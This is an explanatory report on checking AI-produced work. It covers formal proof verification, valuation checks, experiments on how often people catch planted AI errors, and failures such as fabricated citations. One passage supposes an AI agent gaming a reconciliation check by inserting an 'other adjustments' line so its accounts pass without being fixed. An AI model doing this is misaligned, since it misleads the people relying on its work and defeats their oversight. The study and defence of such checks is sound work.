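The Lean check shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true without giving most mathematicians any idea why. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine journalist, who expected that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected that extracting its ideas would take years. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The appeal is well supported, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, but it still leaves Friedman knowing that a conclusion is right without being able to explain it to a student.

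STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

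These rules would make sense even if every submission were correct. A conference has limited space and few reviewers, and its members want ideas they can use in their own work. A video is weak evidence of understanding, because an author could read out an explanation a model wrote, but it puts a named person's reputation behind the paper. Despite the limit of five, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

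An official who has to defend a rule in court would also have little use for a certificate that the reasons exist somewhere in 17 million lines of code. Such a certificate may be enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a bridge's control software can't enter a dangerous state.

### Checking the wrong statement

A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but that statement may not be what its author intended. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, though it still compiles. Nobody could prove this version, but a misstatement can just as easily make a theorem trivial, and an agent will then find a proof quickly.

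Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

Expert readers can usually spot a bad formal statement if it is short. This is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, which the company Axiom has formalised. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Gemini wrote the formal statements about integer sequences that Tsoukalas and colleagues used, and they partly guarded against errors in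 them. Before their agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. People then reviewed the statements it had proved.

A statement can miss the intended problem even when everyone has read it. AlphaProof Nexus correctly proved two of Erdős's conjectures under one meaning of "density", but the statements were then amended to specify another, and the agent had to solve them again. It also correctly solved a version of a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green then explained that the interesting case involved complex numbers, and the agent eventually helped settle that one too.

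Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system formalised. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out.

The same limits apply to software. The search program is proven correct only for sorted lists. If a bank uses it to search an unsorted sanctions list for a customer, the program may report that the customer isn't there when they are, even though the proof is valid. The bank also can't tell from the proof whether the list is a year out of date.

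### A company valuation

Few business analyses are as easy to check as a theorem, but most contain parts that are. For example, when an agent values a company for a buyer, software can conclusively check some parts of the work but not others, as the table shows.

| Part of the valuation | What software can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Every total matches its parts | Whether the formula suits the company |
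| Reconciliation | The balance sheet balances, and cash flows explain the change in cash | Whether the accounts are honest |
| Source matching | Each figure matches the page it cites | Whether that year was typical |
| Comparable companies | Each company's figures are correct, and each fits a written rule if there is one | Whether these companies resemble the target |
| Growth | The spreadsheet uses the rate stated in the memo | Whether the company will grow that fast |

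The open questions can easily matter more than the settled ones. A common formula values a company at C / (r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, r is the buyer's required return and g is cash flow's growth rate after that. If C is $20 million and r is 9%, the company is worth about $333 million at 3% growth and $400 million at 4%, and both calculations pass every check in the table.

The choice of comparable companies has a similar effect. If the target earns $30 million a year and eight similar companies typically sell for 11 times their earnings, the estimate is $330 million. If the agent drops three of the eight as too small and the rest typically sell for 9 times their earnings, the estimate falls to $270 million. Software can confirm that the three are smaller than the others, but not whether size is a good reason to leave them out.

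Exact checks are still worth having because many serious errors are simple. In the earlier example, unchecked AI work was the better choice when an error cost less than $82,500. If software could catch and correct 60% of the errors in both the AI and the human analyses at almost no cost, the AI error rate would fall from 10% to 4%, the human error rate would fall from 4% to 1.6%, and the threshold would rise to $206,250. Cheap checks therefore make AI the better choice for a wider range of work, even when the buyer also runs them on the human work.

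An agent that keeps trying until its work passes may also satisfy the check without fixing the error. If the cash flows don't explain the change in cash, the agent can add a line called "other adjustments" for exactly the missing amount, as a human bookkeeper might, and the accounts will reconcile. A better specification would require every line to match an entry in the company's records, but somebody has to think of that requirement beforehand.

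The buyer can also turn some judgements into checkable rules. For example, it could require the agent to compare the target with every listed company in the same industry that has between half and twice the target's revenue. Software can then check whether the agent followed the rule, and would catch it leaving out companies that lower the price. The buyer's own experts still have to judge whether the rule is fair, but they can debate that once, before anyone knows what price it will produce.

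## Do people catch the errors?

When software can't determine whether work is right, a person has to look for the errors. The Transportation Department planned to have its staff proofread Gemini's drafts, and Harvey expects lawyers to review what its agents write. The share of errors caught, c, depends largely on these reviewers. The earlier examples used invented values for c, such as 50% and 70%. Researchers can measure c by deliberately giving people wrong AI output, and most of the values they have found are lower than the invented ones.

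### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half of them worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as segmenting the market and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do these tasks well.

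The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did badly on it. They had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss this if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials.

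Within each half, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after brief training in writing prompts. Consultants who used AI on the shoe tasks completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored at least 30% higher. The table shows the results for the business case.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
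| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The coherence scores came from graders who didn't know the right answer and judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. By the paper's estimates, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7, while a right one written without it scored about 6. That comparison is rough because only 105 recommendations were wrong. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by the quality of their arguments could easily have chosen a wrong one over a right one.

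The trial doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose the case to make GPT-4 fail. Newer models have also long since replaced GPT-4, and a current one might well solve the case. The finding about people is more likely to last. Professionals working in their own field, with part of their bonus at stake and all the evidence in front of them, did worse with AI than without it. More than half of the AI users still gave the right answer, but the percentages don't measure how often consultants caught GPT-4's errors, because a consultant could also get the right answer by ignoring it.

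### Cognitive surrender

To measure how often people catch an AI's errors, researchers need to know when the AI was wrong and whether the person consulted it. Shaw and Nave (2026) designed their study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, so that they knew both. They gave 1,372 people short puzzles for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

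Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it consulted it only about half the time, but they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it, by about 12 points out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

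Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the remaining 7.1%. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI output with so little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

That name fits some of these cases better than others. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway hasn't surrendered anything by agreeing with a chatbot that gives the same answer. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many participants probably couldn't have caught the error even if they had tried. But the chatbot must also have led some people to miss puzzles they would have solved alone, because accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%.

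It is hard to say whether reviewers at work would do better. A lawyer knows more about contracts than most people know about logic puzzles, and has more to lose. But the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and it is probably harder to stay alert when only one answer in 50 is wrong.

Working conditions greatly affected how many errors people corrected. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, people corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers they received. When they instead earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, they corrected 37.1%.

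### Clinicians and wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have the expertise that puzzle-solvers lack. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions for one group and gave the other group suggestions without errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and those exposed to errors did significantly worse. Their average diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, according to the trial's 2025 preprint.

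A doctor and an AI system can make the same wrong diagnosis independently, because a case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounts for this by comparing consultations in which physicians saw the AI system's diagnosis with consultations in which they didn't. Thirteen family physicians held 260 simulated consultations on difficult cases, and the AI system produced a diagnosis in all of them. When it was wrong, the physicians' first choice matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if they had seen its diagnosis and 38.8% if they hadn't.

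Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points suggests that the display misled some physicians, but fewer than 100 consultations involved a wrong suggestion, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the system and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

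*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

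The table shows how often people gave the right answer in spite of a wrong suggestion.

| Reviewers | Conditions | Right despite wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| General public, Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds per puzzle | 6.2% |
| General public, Shaw and Nave | All conditions combined | 19.7% |
| General public, Shaw and Nave | Payment and feedback | 37.1% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | Reading mammograms | 19.8% |
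| Very experienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | Reading mammograms | 45.5% |

People can accept bad advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study of mostly nurses, participants said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what the right recommendation was.

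### When reviewers should have listened

A low catch rate does little harm if the AI is seldom wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 readings in which clinicians first made their own diagnosis from an image and then saw an AI system's recommendation. They then corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The AI disagreed with the clinician's right answer in only 13 of those 46 readings, so it can't have misled them in the other 33.

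When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians who accepted its recommendation ended up right 95.9% of the time, compared with only 31.7% for those who rejected it. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical of this system would probably have made their diagnoses worse. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners also disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

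Specialists sometimes catch most of the errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. According to the paper, cardiologists who worked with the system identified most of these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, which a cardiologist can check against the patient's file. The error in the brand case was harder to catch because each statement taken from the spreadsheet could be accurate while the recommendation was wrong.

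### Three failures in use

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 for the work. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that didn't exist. He then found about 20 errors, including references to invented academic papers and a made-up quotation from a judge, according to the Associated Press. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o.

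Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. Anyone with a library catalogue could have done this, so the failure was probably one of effort, not expertise. The original report also didn't disclose to the department that Deloitte had used a language model to help write it. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, whereas Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations with such a foundation. Both could be right, because a false footnote doesn't make a conclusion false, but it does remove evidence that readers should have been able to check.

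Courts have seen many more invented references. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. ChatGPT produced six decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz checked one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the answer yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, relied on Schwartz's research and signed the filing without checking it, although federal rules require the lawyer who signs to make a reasonable inquiry. The airline's lawyers then couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

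Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. By November 2025 it held more than 500 and was growing by several a day. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who had no colleague to review their work and may not have known how to look up a case.

The third failure involved decisions about veterans' care. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, had built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

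Veterans Affairs staff were supposed to review the list before anyone cancelled a contract. To do that properly, they had to know what each contract was for and what would happen without it, which the opening pages often don't explain. ProPublica reported that staff had little time or space to argue for keeping a contract. At least two dozen of the flagged contracts had ended by the time of its report, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. Staff might have cancelled some of these without the tool. Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

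The repeated figure of $34 million should have been easy to spot. If 1,100 contracts had each been worth that much, they would have totaled more than $37 billion. A reviewer looking at one contract at a time could have missed the pattern, but sorting the whole list by value would have revealed it immediately.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that an organisation can use AI heavily without a surge in errors comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer, and it reached this after ten months. By then, about 90% of the changes were labelled as written by AI.

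The share of the company's code changes that undid an earlier one declined slightly, when it should have risen if many more changes had been faulty. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same part of the code than to start a new feature there. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at a company where AI was writing most of the code.

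The developers did undo more changes in total. At the level of AI use the company had reached, He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reversions. For the company's customers, the number of faults may matter more than the share of changes that are faulty.

Reversions also undercount errors. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and a security hole or a rounding error in invoices can go unnoticed for years. Programmers who find a fault often write a correction instead of removing the original change, especially once other code depends on it. The check for bug fixes would miss a correction made by a colleague or one made a month later. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a cost to quality.

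Meanwhile, the share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from 19% of changes to 84%. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers approved most of the additional changes without comment.

This seems to reflect a shortage of time more than blind faith in AI. The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on code written by people.

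*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 open-source projects, where AI-written changes were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submitted a lot of AI-written code.

The absence of a surge in reversions would be weaker evidence about other analytic work than about software, because faulty software often crashes or fails a test, so somebody finds out. An error in a company's valuation is hard to see until the buyer has owned the company for a year or two, and it may still be hard to see after that.

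### What a list of failures can't show

Critics of AI often cite cases like Deloitte's as evidence that the systems are unreliable, and defenders reply that a few hundred bad filings are nothing among millions. Neither can be right on this evidence alone, because a list of known failures doesn't give an error rate. If people have used AI for N pieces of work, a share e of these contain an error, and somebody discovers and reports a share d of those errors, the number of known failures is

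k = N × e × d

Only k, the number of bad filings that courts have discovered, is public, and it isn't enough to determine the error rate. Suppose k is 500. If lawyers and litigants have filed 10 million documents written with AI, and courts discover half of the bad ones, the error rate is 0.01%. If they have filed 100,000, and courts discover one in 20 of the bad ones, the error rate is 10%, which is a thousand times higher.

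A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's database would grow if models invented more cases, but it could also grow while models improved, if more people used them or if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often.

The list also over-represents fabricated references relative to errors of judgement, which may well be more common and more harmful. An invented court case is easy to prove, because an opponent has reason to search for it and will find nothing. But if a memo cites a real case and misses a better one, people may never notice the omission.

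One known failure is enough to show that a certain kind of review can miss a certain kind of error. In the Deloitte case, for example, a large firm and a government department both missed invented references.

To estimate how many errors remain, an organisation can have two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, so if the two work independently, the first reviewer's 30 errors are probably about 75% of the total. That makes the total about 40. The reviewers found 36 between them, so about 4 remain. The true total is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

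### How to review AI work

Reviewers need enough time. Under the 30-second limit, people corrected about one wrong answer in 16, and the company that doubled its output had many more silent approvals. He et al. recommend that organisations set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and decide in advance which work can go out without human review.

General training in AI doesn't reliably help people catch errors. The consultants who had learned to write prompts did worse on the brand case than those who hadn't, though the difference was only marginally significant, and the physicians in the trial with inserted errors had all taken a 20-hour AI course. A specific warning appears to work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with the help of an AI system that was wrong about one type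 of sample. People who were told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples. Those who were told it was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those who were told it was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13%. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the second draws attention to the errors. The warning didn't make people less accurate when the AI was right.

Incentives and quick feedback also helped in the puzzle experiments, but Shaw and Nave tested the two together, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback is harder to provide at work, where the right answer may be unknown. A firm could provide it by adding known errors to some drafts, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and removing the errors before the work goes out. The firm could also use the results to estimate c for its own staff, at least for errors like those it planted.

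Someone who reads only the finished memo can judge little more than how convincing it is, and AI made wrong recommendations more convincing. Reviewers should therefore have the source documents and spend part of their time reading them. In the brand case, that meant reading the interviews before accepting what the spreadsheet seemed to show. Software can confirm that each reference exists, so people can focus on checking whether the source supports the claim.

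Some of this checking amounts to redoing the work. In *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul*, St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei (2026) describe their research team's nine-month trial of language models at a car company. Their job shifted from doing research to verifying outputs, and they concluded that AI shouldn't analyse data by itself. They used models from 2024 and relied on their own experience, so this is weak evidence about current systems, but it suggests that a firm should count the reviewer's hours when it calculates what AI saves.

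It may also help to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. The clinicians in the ear study did this and benefited greatly from the AI's advice, but the study didn't test showing them the AI's answer first. The firm can also see how often its reviewers are right without help, which matters because a reviewer who can't do the task alone is unlikely to catch a plausible mistake in it.

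A firm that cannot review all of the AI's work can start with the answers in which the AI expressed least confidence, provided it has proved more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The firm should also check a random sample of the rest, because an AI that misreads a question may still be confident in its answer.
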